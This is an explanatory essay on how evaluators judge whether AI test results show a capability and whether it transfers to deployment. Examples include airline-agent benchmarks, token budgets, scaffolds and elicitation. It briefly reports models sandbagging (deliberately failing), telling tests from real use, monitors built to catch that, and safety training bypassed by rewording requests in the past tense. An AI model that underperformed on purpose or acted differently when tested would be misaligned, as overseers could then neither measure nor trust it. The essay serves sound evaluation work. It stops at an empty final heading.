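# How evaluators assess whether an AI capability transfers to new deployment settings

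## The two questions behind a test result

An AI evaluation is a systematic assessment of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or what effects its use may have. Companies, government institutes and independent researchers evaluate models before release, and the results help determine who may use a model and for what. Each evaluation tests the model under one set of conditions, but people then use it under others. Anyone who relies on the result has to judge whether it is accurate for the test conditions and how far it applies to the new ones.

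A result on τ-Bench Airline, a test from the company Sierra, illustrates the difficulty. In this test, an AI system acts as an airline's customer-service agent, and a second language model plays the customer. The system has to find out what the customer wants, look up and change bookings in a database, and follow a written policy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 20.8% across thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The score is the estimated probability that five independent attempts at a task would all succeed, averaged over the 50 tasks.

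An airline that reads this figure needs to know whether these models can do the work at all, and whether one that can will also do it with the airline's own customers, bookings and rules. Neither answer follows from the 20.8%. A system that succeeds in four attempts out of five on every task would score only about 33% on this measure (0.8 to the fifth power), so a fairly capable system can still score low. Flaws in the test also lowered the average, which roughly doubled when Kirgis and colleagues left out the tasks with errors or ambiguities. Even a perfect score would leave the second question open, because real customers may push harder than a simulated one.

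Stating the two questions precisely requires five terms. A model is a trained neural network, such as the one underneath a chatbot. The scaffold is the surrounding software, made up of tools, instructions and feedback loops that let the model search a database, run a program or try again after an error. Together, a model and scaffold can form an agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human help. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full capability through prompts, tools, more computation or further training.

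Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, given proper prompts and equipment, while propensity is what it tends to do. A model that could write working malware but refuses every request for it has the capability but not the propensity. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between how a model could behave in deployment and how it would behave, though they call the second "alignment".

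The airline's first question is whether the model has the capability under any of the stated conditions, which is a doubt about existence. Its second is whether a capability the model has will show in an untested setting, which is a doubt about transfer. The test setting is the tasks, users and environment of the evaluation, and the target setting is the tasks, users and environment that someone wants to make a claim about.

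Evaluators want useful capabilities to transfer to new settings, but worry that dangerous ones will too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research, mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A company that wants to protect its own code would ask whether the agent would find a similar share of the vulnerabilities there. A government would also ask whether the same model could find the other 23% with more tools and time, since an attacker can add both.

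### The chain from score to use

Kirgis and colleagues treat a decision to deploy an agent as the end of a chain of inferences. The first is from score to capability, and it holds if high-scoring agents are capable and low-scoring agents are not. The next is from capability to usefulness in the real world. Another is from capability to safe deployment, because an agent can be good at its work and still do damage. In their example, one coding agent fails through a small syntax error and another fails by deleting an entire branch of the code, but a pass-or-fail mark doesn't distinguish between them.

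The first link fails when a score misstates an agent's capability. The score is too high if the agent finds the benchmark's answers on the internet and copies them. It is too low if a missing tool, a faulty marking rule or an unwarranted refusal stops a capable agent from showing what it can do. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should be more concerned about scores that are too low.

Even when a test measures an agent's capability accurately, the result may not predict how the agent performs in deployment, where it may face longer tasks, a different context, or more or less help. The agent may also perform better in deployment than in the test. If it failed because the test's scaffold lacked a tool, it may succeed where somebody supplies that tool, so a low score does not show that the agent will fail after release.

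The two links are harder to separate in practice than on paper because, as Kirgis and colleagues concede in a footnote, the same fact can belong to either. Suppose a test of hacking skill stops each agent after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If the evaluator claims to have measured the agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, the limit spoils the measurement and breaks the first link. If the claim covers only this model with this scaffold and this token budget, the measurement is sound, and the limit becomes a problem of transfer to attackers with larger budgets. Evaluators can keep the two problems apart only if they first state the conditions of the claim.

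### Older forms of the chain

Kirgis and colleagues match their first two links to internal and external validity, citing Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). Internal validity is how accurately a result describes what the evaluator measured in the test setting, and external validity is how well the result holds outside that setting.

Paskov and colleagues apply both terms to general-purpose AI. Under internal validity, they discuss results that change with the phrasing of a question, the structure of the test, or chance. For example, scores on one set of graduate-level science questions were noisy across ten runs with the same style of prompt. Their example for external validity is Meta's safety testing of its model Llama 3. Meta measured how often the model complied with requests for harmful content, but anyone who has a copy of the model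 can cheaply remove its safeguards by further training. Meta's result may have been right about the model as released, but it was a poor guide to how an altered copy would behave.

The two papers draw the line between internal and external validity in different places. Paskov and colleagues count strong elicitation as support for external validity, while Kirgis and colleagues list missing tools and conflicting prompts mainly as threats to internal validity. The token limit raises the same problem of classification. When the claim is about what a model can do at all, weak elicitation leaves doubt about whether the capability exists, so it seems best to treat it under that question.

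Educational testing has a more detailed version of the chain. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that the literature on validity gave more guidance on how to collect each kind of evidence than on which kinds a specific case calls for. He proposed tying the evidence to the details of the intended interpretation of a score. The Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* credits him with the framework that grew out of this approach and traces its ideas to Lee Cronbach's work of the 1970s and earlier.

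*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the framework, sets out four inferences. The table applies each one to the airline test, using invented faults.

| Step | What the evaluator infers | How it could fail in the airline test |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The mark captures what the agent did | The marking rule rejects a correct cancellation |
| Generalization | The score reflects performance across the whole range of the test | The 50 tasks are easier than the range of requests they stand for |
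| Extrapolation | The score reflects performance in the real world | Real customers argue for longer than the simulated one |
| Decision (or "implications") | The score justifies an action | The airline lets the agent grant refunds of any size, although one bad refund is costly |

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the same framework, lists item wording and rater training under scoring, the sampling plan and number of items under generalization, and the authenticity of the context under extrapolation. A larger benchmark can therefore strengthen generalization without strengthening extrapolation. The practical guide advises testers to concentrate on the most questionable assumptions. For AI systems, those will often concern extrapolation, though many evaluators find it easier to add questions.

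Kane's steps map only roughly onto the two doubts. Scoring bears on whether the capability exists, and extrapolation bears on whether it transfers. Generalization falls between them because it concerns further tasks of the same kind as those in the test, and the chain in Kirgis and colleagues has no separate place for it. The decision has to take all three earlier steps into account.

Evaluators also have reason to be cautious about borrowing the scheme. Kane wrote about tests for people, and examiners know roughly which skills go together in a person. Bengio and colleagues describe AI systems' capabilities as "jagged", noting that leading systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. That combination would be very odd in a human candidate. An examiner's sense of what a good mark implies is therefore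 a weak guide to what an AI system can do, and evaluators need separate evidence to support the extrapolation.

### Tasks, users and environments

A target setting can differ from the test in its tasks, its users or its environment. Tasks are what the system is asked to do. Users are the people who ask and who act on the answer. The environment is the tools, networks and institutions in which the system works. Bengio and colleagues use "deployment environment" more broadly, to cover the use case and its technical and institutional context, but the narrower definition makes it easier to see what an evaluator left untested.

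Their report gives examples of each kind of failure. A small change to a task, such as adding irrelevant information to a mathematics problem, can significantly reduce a model's accuracy. Users can get round a model's safety training by rewording a harmful request, for instance by putting it in the past tense, so the model's propensity to refuse does not carry over. A model's accuracy on its own also does not reliably predict how well a person and the model do together. Something in the environment, such as a pop-up advertisement on a website, can derail an agent's whole task. Work can also fall short of an institution's standards. In one study, an agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

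Deployment often changes several of these at once. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. This could count as a change of task, since the questions are different, or a change of users, since different people are likely to ask them. A company that launches a product in Addis Ababa faces both changes, and probably different networks and institutions as well. The division is most useful for planning tests in which the evaluator changes one thing and holds the others constant.

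### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that tests before deployment do not reliably predict an AI system's usefulness or risk in the real world. They cite a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Another study examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses.

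The gap matters because companies and governments base release decisions partly on evaluations. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models that present systemic risk, and a code of practice sets out commitments for those who sign it. Testing has also become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that the gap needs closing promptly. It relies on the same international report, so it is better evidence of political attention than of the gap itself.

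The evidence in that report ends in December 2025, and developers may have fixed some of the failures since then. The gap also has more than one cause, and a better model would not necessarily remove them. Some benchmarks did not measure the intended skill, because models could reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut or had seen the questions in training. Others measured the skill properly, but in conditions unlike real use. The term "evaluation gap" covers both the first problem, which is a failure of internal validity, and the second, which is a failure of external validity.

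### When a deployed system fails

Suppose an airline deploys an agent that scored well on a benchmark, and in the first week the agent cancels a ticket and refunds the fare against policy. The airline cannot tell from the refund alone why this happened. Perhaps the agent never could apply the policy and passed the test because few of the tasks depended on it. Or it can apply the policy but gave in because this customer kept arguing after three refusals, which the benchmark's simulated customer seldom did. The request may have combined two bookings in a way that no benchmark task did. Or the airline's database may have returned a fare code that the scaffold could not interpret.

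To find out which it was, the airline would have to rebuild the case in stages. It could start with a simple request under the same rule in the original test setup, then introduce the real request, the real customer's messages, and the live database, one at a time. Each stage would need several runs because the same input can produce different outputs. Repeated failure at the first stage would suggest a missing capability, or poor elicitation that a better prompt might fix. Failure that begins only at a later stage would suggest a transfer problem caused by the change made at that stage. The airline needs to know this before it spends money on a fix, because a stronger model will not help much if the problem is a fare code that the scaffold cannot read.

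## What it means for a model to have a capability

An evaluator who asks whether a capability transfers assumes that a model can have the capability without showing it in every setting. Whether that assumption makes sense depends on what a capability is. Philosophers and specialists in educational testing give different answers, which affect how far an evaluator can separate doubt about whether a model has a capability from doubt about whether that capability transfers.

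### Success if the model tried

Philosophers have often analysed a person's ability to do something as the conditional that they would do it if they tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt this idea to language models. Roughly, they hold that a model has the capability to do a task if it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

Most people in machine learning probably hold a simple view of capability, on which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, including the prompt, the tools and the settings for choosing each word. One failure therefore doesn't disprove a capability, because the model may succeed under other conditions. But this view also counts coincidental success as capability. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives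 the right answer without doing the sum. Models can also succeed in real evaluations without the ability being tested. GPT-4 had largely memorized a dataset of causes and effects that researchers used to test causal reasoning. BERT, an older language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as looking for shared words. Its score fell when researchers wrote examples that defeated the shortcuts.

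Harding and Sharadin say that a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. This doesn't require the model to have intentions. Under their two-part test, the answer should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer will change from 57 to 58 when 23 becomes 24, but will stay at 57 when the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. A model that repeats 57 on instruction fails the first part, and one that picks random numbers between 50 and 60 fails the second. The evaluator discards the outputs that weren't attempts and checks whether the model reliably succeeded in the rest under any of the conditions tried.

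The test suits some tasks better than others. In translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. It is also unclear how much an evaluator must reword a memorized question before it counts as new.

A harder objection concerns safety training. Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet most people would say the training had removed the capability. Harding and Sharadin reply that they could amend their account to count an attempt only if it is practically available to the model, meaning the model has some real chance of making it. Existing safety training is less thorough. In their view, it mostly makes harmful attempts rarer and leaves them about as likely to succeed, so it changes propensity more than capability.

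### Performance and competence

The idea that a model can have a capability it doesn't show goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated competence from performance. Competence is roughly what someone can do in favourable conditions, and performance is what they do when other factors interfere. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the example of a person who can't read because their view is obstructed but still has the capacity to read.

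Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarizes his argument that giving people and machines a task in different ways can make their scores a misleading measure of competence. Harding and Sharadin extend this to comparisons between models. The same prompt may handicap one model more than another, so they recommend comparing each model under the conditions that suit it best. An evaluator could abuse this advice by choosing a prompt that contains the answer, but the model would then be copying, which wouldn't count as attempting the task.

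Evaluators could also use the distinction to excuse any failure. An evaluator who claims that the conditions hid a model's competence needs evidence besides the failure. The usual evidence is that the model succeeds when those conditions are changed.

### What a score estimates

In educational testing, examiners estimate ability from answers, and the field has several theories of how ability and answers are related. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators already rely on these theories, usually without saying so.

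The simplest is classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century:

observed score = true score + error

The error is unrelated to the test-taker's ability and averages zero, so the average score over many equivalent tests approaches the true score. Most AI benchmarks report the share of correct answers, which amounts to adopting this theory and treating every question as equally informative. On this view, a model's capability is its average performance on questions like those in the benchmark.

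In item response theory, the chance of a correct answer depends on both the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Its common form gives this probability as σ(aθ − b), where θ is ability, b is difficulty, a is how strongly the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If a and θ are both 1, the test-taker has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Two models with the same number of correct answers can receive different ability estimates, depending on which questions they got right.

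Skill-mastery models, which psychometricians call cognitive diagnostic models, replace the single ability with a list of skills. For example, working out 3 + 4 − 1 takes addition and subtraction. A test-taker with both skills may still slip, and one who lacks either may still guess correctly, so the model includes a slip rate and a guess rate for each question. With a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 25%, someone with both skills answers correctly 90% of the time, and someone who lacks either does so 25% of the time. A more elaborate version lets some skills depend on others.

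Jo and Wilson applied these theories to the same set of AI answers and got different results. One model from the Qwen family was equally accurate at sorting words into categories and at spotting sarcasm, but its estimated ability under item response theory was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier. The two skill models also led to different conclusions about social reasoning. With the basic one, poor film recommendations could be explained only by a lack of social reasoning, while the more elaborate one allowed for a lack of world knowledge as part of the explanation. So an evaluator's finding that a model lacks a particular skill may depend on which skills the evaluator listed.

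### Shifts that do not cancel out

These theories all treat error as random, which is a reasonable assumption for people. Jo and Wilson argue that it fails for AI systems, whose results move in a consistent direction when the phrasing, settings or surrounding text change. They therefore add terms to the classical equation:

score on a question = capability on that question + shift from phrasing + shift from settings + shift from context + random error

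Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the random error but not necessarily the shifts. If a benchmark's phrasing raises a model's score by 10 points, it will do so with a thousand questions as well as with fifty. If customers' phrasing lowers the score by 5 points, the deployed model will do 15 points worse than the test suggested, although its underlying capability is unchanged. Evaluators who doubt that a capability exists are unsure about the capability term, while those who doubt that it transfers are unsure how the shifts will differ in the target setting.

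An evaluator who sees only the total needs a further assumption to separate the terms. Jo and Wilson assume that the shifts from phrasing average zero across all the natural ways of asking a question. This may not hold for a typical benchmark, where each question is asked in only one way and the same people or process wrote them all. Jo and Wilson therefore propose asking each question in many ways.

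They tried this on seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using eight tasks such as finding a rhyme, judging causes and spotting invalid arguments. For each question they drew 20 phrasings at random from about 150 that people had checked, and shuffled any answer options. They then compared accuracy on the original phrasing with average accuracy on the new ones.

Scores on the original phrasing were off by as much as 15 percentage points. On the rhyming task, they understated the performance of one Llama model and overstated that of a Qwen and a Gemma model. Some rankings also changed. On causal judgement, a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model each scored higher than a larger one from the same family on the original questions but lower on the rephrased ones.

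For individual questions, the typical distance between the result on one phrasing and the average over all phrasings ranged from 10 to 50 points. Some of this spread may be random, because the model seems to have answered each phrasing only once. A model that gets a question right half the time, whatever the phrasing, would also show a spread of 50 points. Randomness has less effect on the differences between task averages because each average covers many questions.

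A smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini found gaps of up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger gaps on graduate-level science questions. All these models are now old, so the gaps may differ in size for current models. Jo and Wilson present the average over 20 phrasings as a check on whether a conclusion holds when the wording changes, and it is not a measure of the model's true capability.

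### Capability and reliability

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts at ten tasks. One always completes the same six and always fails the other four, while the other completes every task in three out of five attempts. A developer could work on the first agent's four weak tasks or avoid assigning them to it, but the second agent could fail at any of the ten. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this point to the US standards agency NIST and argues that evaluators should measure reliability as well as capability.

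The comment draws on a study of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. The published version by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It uses twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
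- Robustness is whether it keeps its accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how much harm follows when it does.

The study's measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The first agent above scores 1 and the second scores 0.04.

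Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, then tried five rewordings, simulated faults at a rate of 20%, and altered data formats. They used GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled faults and changed formats well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, so other scaffolds might give different reliability profiles.

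Among these metrics, consistency describes repeated attempts under the same conditions, while robustness measures transfer across small changes by comparing accuracy before and after a change. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when the evaluator rewords the instructions has a prompt robustness of 0.75. A model that stays at 40% scores a perfect 1, even though it is less capable on either wording.

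Reliability is also part of Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability, but they let the required level vary with the task. An airline probably wouldn't say that an agent can handle refunds if it gets them right three times in five. A government worried about malware would say that a model with the same success rate at writing it has that capability, because an attacker can try again.

### The argument that the two doubts are one

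These accounts let the conditions for success vary, so a sceptic could argue that there is no real distinction between the two doubts. The sceptic would reason that a capability is success under suitable conditions, and that the evaluator chooses which conditions are suitable. If a model passes a test and then fails in deployment, the evaluator can therefore call the deployment conditions suitable and conclude that the model never had the capability. On this view, an airline agent that gives in to persistent customers lacks the skill of applying the policy to such customers, and no skill has failed to transfer.

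On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability only if its genuine attempts at a task reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions. Failing under other conditions doesn't mean it lacks the capability. They call this a generic ability and contrast it with the ability to do the task in a particular deployment. A model behind a content filter that blocked every harmful output would still have the generic ability to produce such outputs, but not the ability to produce them in that deployment.

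The airline agent lacks the ability to apply the policy in that deployment, but the sceptic can't infer from this that it lacks the generic ability. The distinction is useful because it leads to a prediction. If the agent has the generic ability, it should succeed again when somebody changes the conditions that got in the way.

The conditions of a test are mostly the evaluator's choice. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and trained parameters and treat the scaffold as part of the conditions, but they admit that this boundary is largely a convention. Evaluators also choose how long a model may work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) had to convert published limits into approximate numbers of tokens because evaluations used different stopping rules. But choosing the conditions doesn't determine the result. An evaluator can allow 4,000 tokens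 or 16,000, but has to run the test to find out how the model does with each.

### The token budget as a hard case

The token limit that Kirgis and colleagues describe is the sceptic's best example, because which doubt it raises seems to depend only on how the evaluator words the claim.

Changing the token budget can show what kind of failure has occurred. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested five versions of a model on arithmetic. Each solved 19.5 to 27.6 percentage points more problems with 16,384 tokens than with 4,096, so results from the smaller budget left out much of what the models could do. Each version then went through twenty rounds of further training on answers alone. The versions previously trained on repeated solutions lost about 70 points even with the larger budget. The extra tokens now recovered little, so a limited budget could not explain most of the failure.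 This doesn't prove that the skill was gone, since training on bare answers may have made the models less likely to work through a problem, and a different prompt might have helped.

Token budgets can also distort comparisons. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems in English and Turkish. When the models wrote out longer reasoning before answering, the share of English attempts that hit the token limit rose from 27.9% to 86.7%, while the Turkish share reached only 39.9%. The models also went from looking stronger in one language to looking stronger in the other. The paper attributes such differences to the reasoning mode and token budget, and doesn't treat them as evidence of ability in either language.

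The problem is hardest when performance never levels off. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which cybersecurity agents improved log-linearly with the number of tokens, meaning that each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same amount to the score. No budget in that range shows the agents' full capability, and evaluators can't determine from the results which budget is suitable. The question "can this model carry out the attack?" then has no single answer, but an evaluator can report the answer for each budget.

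### Different tests for different doubts

Evaluators can distinguish whether a capability exists from whether it transfers if they fix the conditions before testing. Suppose an evaluator of hacking skill considers budgets of up to 10 million tokens with a listed set of tools. The capability exists if the model can succeed anywhere within those limits, and transfer concerns conditions outside them, such as an attacker with 100 million tokens. Another evaluator might set the limit at 100 million tokens, and whether the model could succeed for that attacker would then be a question of existence. Evaluators choose where to draw the line, but they need different evidence for existence than for transfer.

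To find out whether a model has the capability, evaluators try different prompts, tools and budgets within the limits. They check that the best results aren't flukes or copied answers, and stop once the model succeeds reliably under one set of conditions. Failures under other conditions don't disprove the claim, although a long run of them makes it less likely.

To estimate transfer, evaluators test the system as people will use it, sample tasks, users and environments from the target setting, and count every failure. Reporting only the best result is reasonable when trying to find out whether a model can do a task, but it would badly overstate how well the system will do in deployment.

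Evaluators who set the test conditions after seeing the results can classify any failure as whichever kind suits them. Harding and Sharadin ask evaluators to register in advance how they will test whether a model is trying. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed. Neither practice guarantees that the chosen conditions are sensible. A developer could commit to a tiny token budget and then truthfully report that it found no dangerous capability within it. For dangerous capabilities, the limits should allow for whatever resources a plausible attacker could have.

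### Three models that fail alike

In a hypothetical example, an airline tests three models as customer-service agents. Each completes 80% of the benchmark tasks but only 40% of real requests. The first had memorized many of the benchmark's answers. The second receives incomplete information, because real customers leave out details that the benchmark's simulated customer always gave. The third lacks a fare calculator, which the benchmark provided but the airline's system does not.

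The two scores can't tell these cases apart, so the airline runs three comparisons, changing one thing in each. It writes new tasks of the same kind and runs them in the original test setup. It then reruns real requests with the missing details filled in, and finally reruns the original requests with the fare calculator added. In the simplest case, the models would complete these shares of the tasks:

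| Cause of failure | Benchmark | Real requests | New tasks, test setup | Real requests, details added | Real requests, tool added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Incomplete information | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Missing tool | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% |

The first model does poorly on the new tasks, so its benchmark score wasn't good evidence of the capability, and the airline again doubts whether the model has it. The other two models still do well on tasks they haven't seen, which suggests that they have the capability and that something in the deployment blocks it. The last two comparisons show what is blocking it.

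Real results would be harder to interpret. A model might have both of the last two problems, so that adding the details helps only when it also has the calculator. The airline would therefore have to test the two changes together as well as separately. The new tasks must also be as hard as the old ones, or the score could fall because the tasks are harder rather than because the model had memorized the old ones.

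People can also disagree about what the job includes when a request is missing information. A good human agent asks for a missing booking number, so the airline might say that a model that doesn't ask lacks part of the capability. The airline can check by rerunning the incomplete requests with an instruction to ask for anything missing. If the model then completes 80% of them, it was able to ask but tended not to, which is a problem of propensity. If it keeps guessing no matter which prompt the airline tries, it probably can't do that part of the job.

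## Finding out whether a capability exists

Evaluators testing whether a model can do a task at all have to treat successes and failures differently. If the model writes a working exploit for a program, it can do that task, unless it copied the code or succeeded by luck. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the evaluator may not have elicited it.

A model can fail a test for a capability it has, which is a false negative, or pass a test for one it lacks, which is a false positive. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms for tests of dangerous capabilities. In these tests, a false negative can lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, and a false positive can lead it to restrict a harmless one.

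### How much a pass or a failure is worth

Bayes' rule, which gives the change in a probability after new evidence, can quantify the difference. For example, an evaluator might think there is a 50% probability that a model can carry out a certain cyberattack. In the evaluator's test, a model with the capability passes 60% of the time and a model without it passes 5%.

Probability of the capability after a pass = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.92

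Probability of the capability after a failure = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

So a pass makes the evaluator fairly sure that the model has the capability, but after a failure there is still almost a one-in-three chance that it does. Three independent failures would lower that chance to about 0.07, because 0.40³ and 0.95³ would replace 0.40 and 0.95 in the second formula.

But failures of the same model are seldom independent. Suppose all three tests use the same setup, there is a 30% chance that it lacks a tool the model needs, and a capable model's other failures are independent. A capable model would then fail all three tests about 30% of the time, compared with 6% if every failure were independent. After three failures, the probability that the model has the capability would be about 0.26, hardly lower than after one. The evaluator learns more by changing the setup between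 tests than by repeating the same flawed test, which adds very little information.

Both error rates affect how much evaluators can learn from a test result. If better prompts and tools raised a capable model's pass rate from 60% to 90%, a single failure would lower the probability that the model has the capability to about 0.10. If leaked answers raised an incapable model's pass rate from 5% to 30%, a pass would raise that probability only to 0.67. Evaluators rarely know either rate, but they have found many of the factors that affect them.

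### Why capable models fail

When a model works as an agent, its performance depends heavily on the scaffold. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, compared scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. An evaluator who tries only one scaffold can easily mistake the scaffold's limits for the model's.

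Prompt wording seems to matter less for recent reasoning models on simple multiple-choice tests. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but that spread wasn't statistically significant on so few questions.

Epoch AI found larger differences in scores between the companies that host open models. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports from Epoch AI's chart that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the same science questions through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones, and some refused requests when they received too many. Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do in its published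 results. The gap therefore shows how inaccurate a careless evaluator's scores could be. Checking a few results against the developer's own scores would catch most errors of that size.

The computer that runs the test can also cause failures. Anthropic found that a brief spike in memory use could shut down an agent's working environment during a task the agent would otherwise have completed. It then ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, under six resource settings to measure how much the limits affected scores.

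Kirgis and colleagues collected further cases from records of agents' work. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organization, raised performance on a hacking test by 10% just by installing software packages that the standard scaffold lacked. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Token budgets matter too, since some hacking agents' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens.

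Refusals also lower scores, even when a model has the skill being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was underestimating models on a hacking test because some ended the task abruptly and others quietly stopped working on it. An abrupt ending is easy to recognize as a refusal, but quietly stopping can look like a lack of skill unless somebody reads the transcript.

Sometimes a model does a task correctly but is scored as failing. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, which involves reproducing scientific results, the accepted range for numerical answers was too narrow, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17% too low. Better prompting would not have fixed either problem, so the evaluators had to check the scoring against answers they knew were correct.

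### Bringing a capability out

Evaluators elicit a capability by trial and error. If an evaluator tries many versions of a prompt and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with each of fifty prompts, and the evaluator tests each prompt on 100 questions. If the scores differ only by chance, the best will be about 61%.

Governments in ten jurisdictions recommend splitting the questions to avoid this. *Best Practice*, from their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using two to five questions to get a feel for the model's behaviour, 70–80% of the questions to tune the setup, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, but it is important that the evaluator doesn't look at the final questions while tuning, so that a prompt that did well by luck on the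 tuning questions has no advantage on the final ones.

Repeated attempts can reveal a skill that appears only some of the time. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is a suitable measure when an attacker could keep trying and would recognize a success. It is a poor measure when a model can succeed by guessing, because a model that picks at random among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts.

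To keep refusals from hiding a capability, evaluators usually test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Outside evaluators can get this version only if the developer cooperates. Charnock and colleagues also recommend giving outside evaluators access to the model's written reasoning, which can help them distinguish a refusal from an inability.

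Further training can reveal skills that prompts don't. An evaluator trains the model on examples of the task and tests it on new ones. Success is harder to interpret than with prompting, because the model may have learned the skill from the examples. The fewer examples it needed, the more likely it already had most of the skill. For a dangerous capability, it matters less whether the model already had the skill if an attacker could afford the same training.

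A model may also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Better tools won't help much because the model isn't trying to succeed. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which a model openly stated this intention in its written reasoning, but evaluators can't count on models to do so. They can look for odd patterns, such as failure on easy questions alongside success on hard ones, or use further training to push the model towards correct answers. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its February progress report that it had improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. If a monitor finds nothing, sandbagging is less likely but still possible.

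Outside evaluators often have little time to test for a capability. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators may not be able to fix a broken test and rerun it in that time, so their failure to find a capability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what likely misusers could do. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers reported for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reported results from five attempts on long virology questions, OpenAI from twelve on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind from 10 to 50 on its hacking tests. The institute found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI,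 DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. They may have done some without reporting it, but readers can't give much weight to a low score without knowing how hard the evaluator tried to raise it.

### Why incapable models pass

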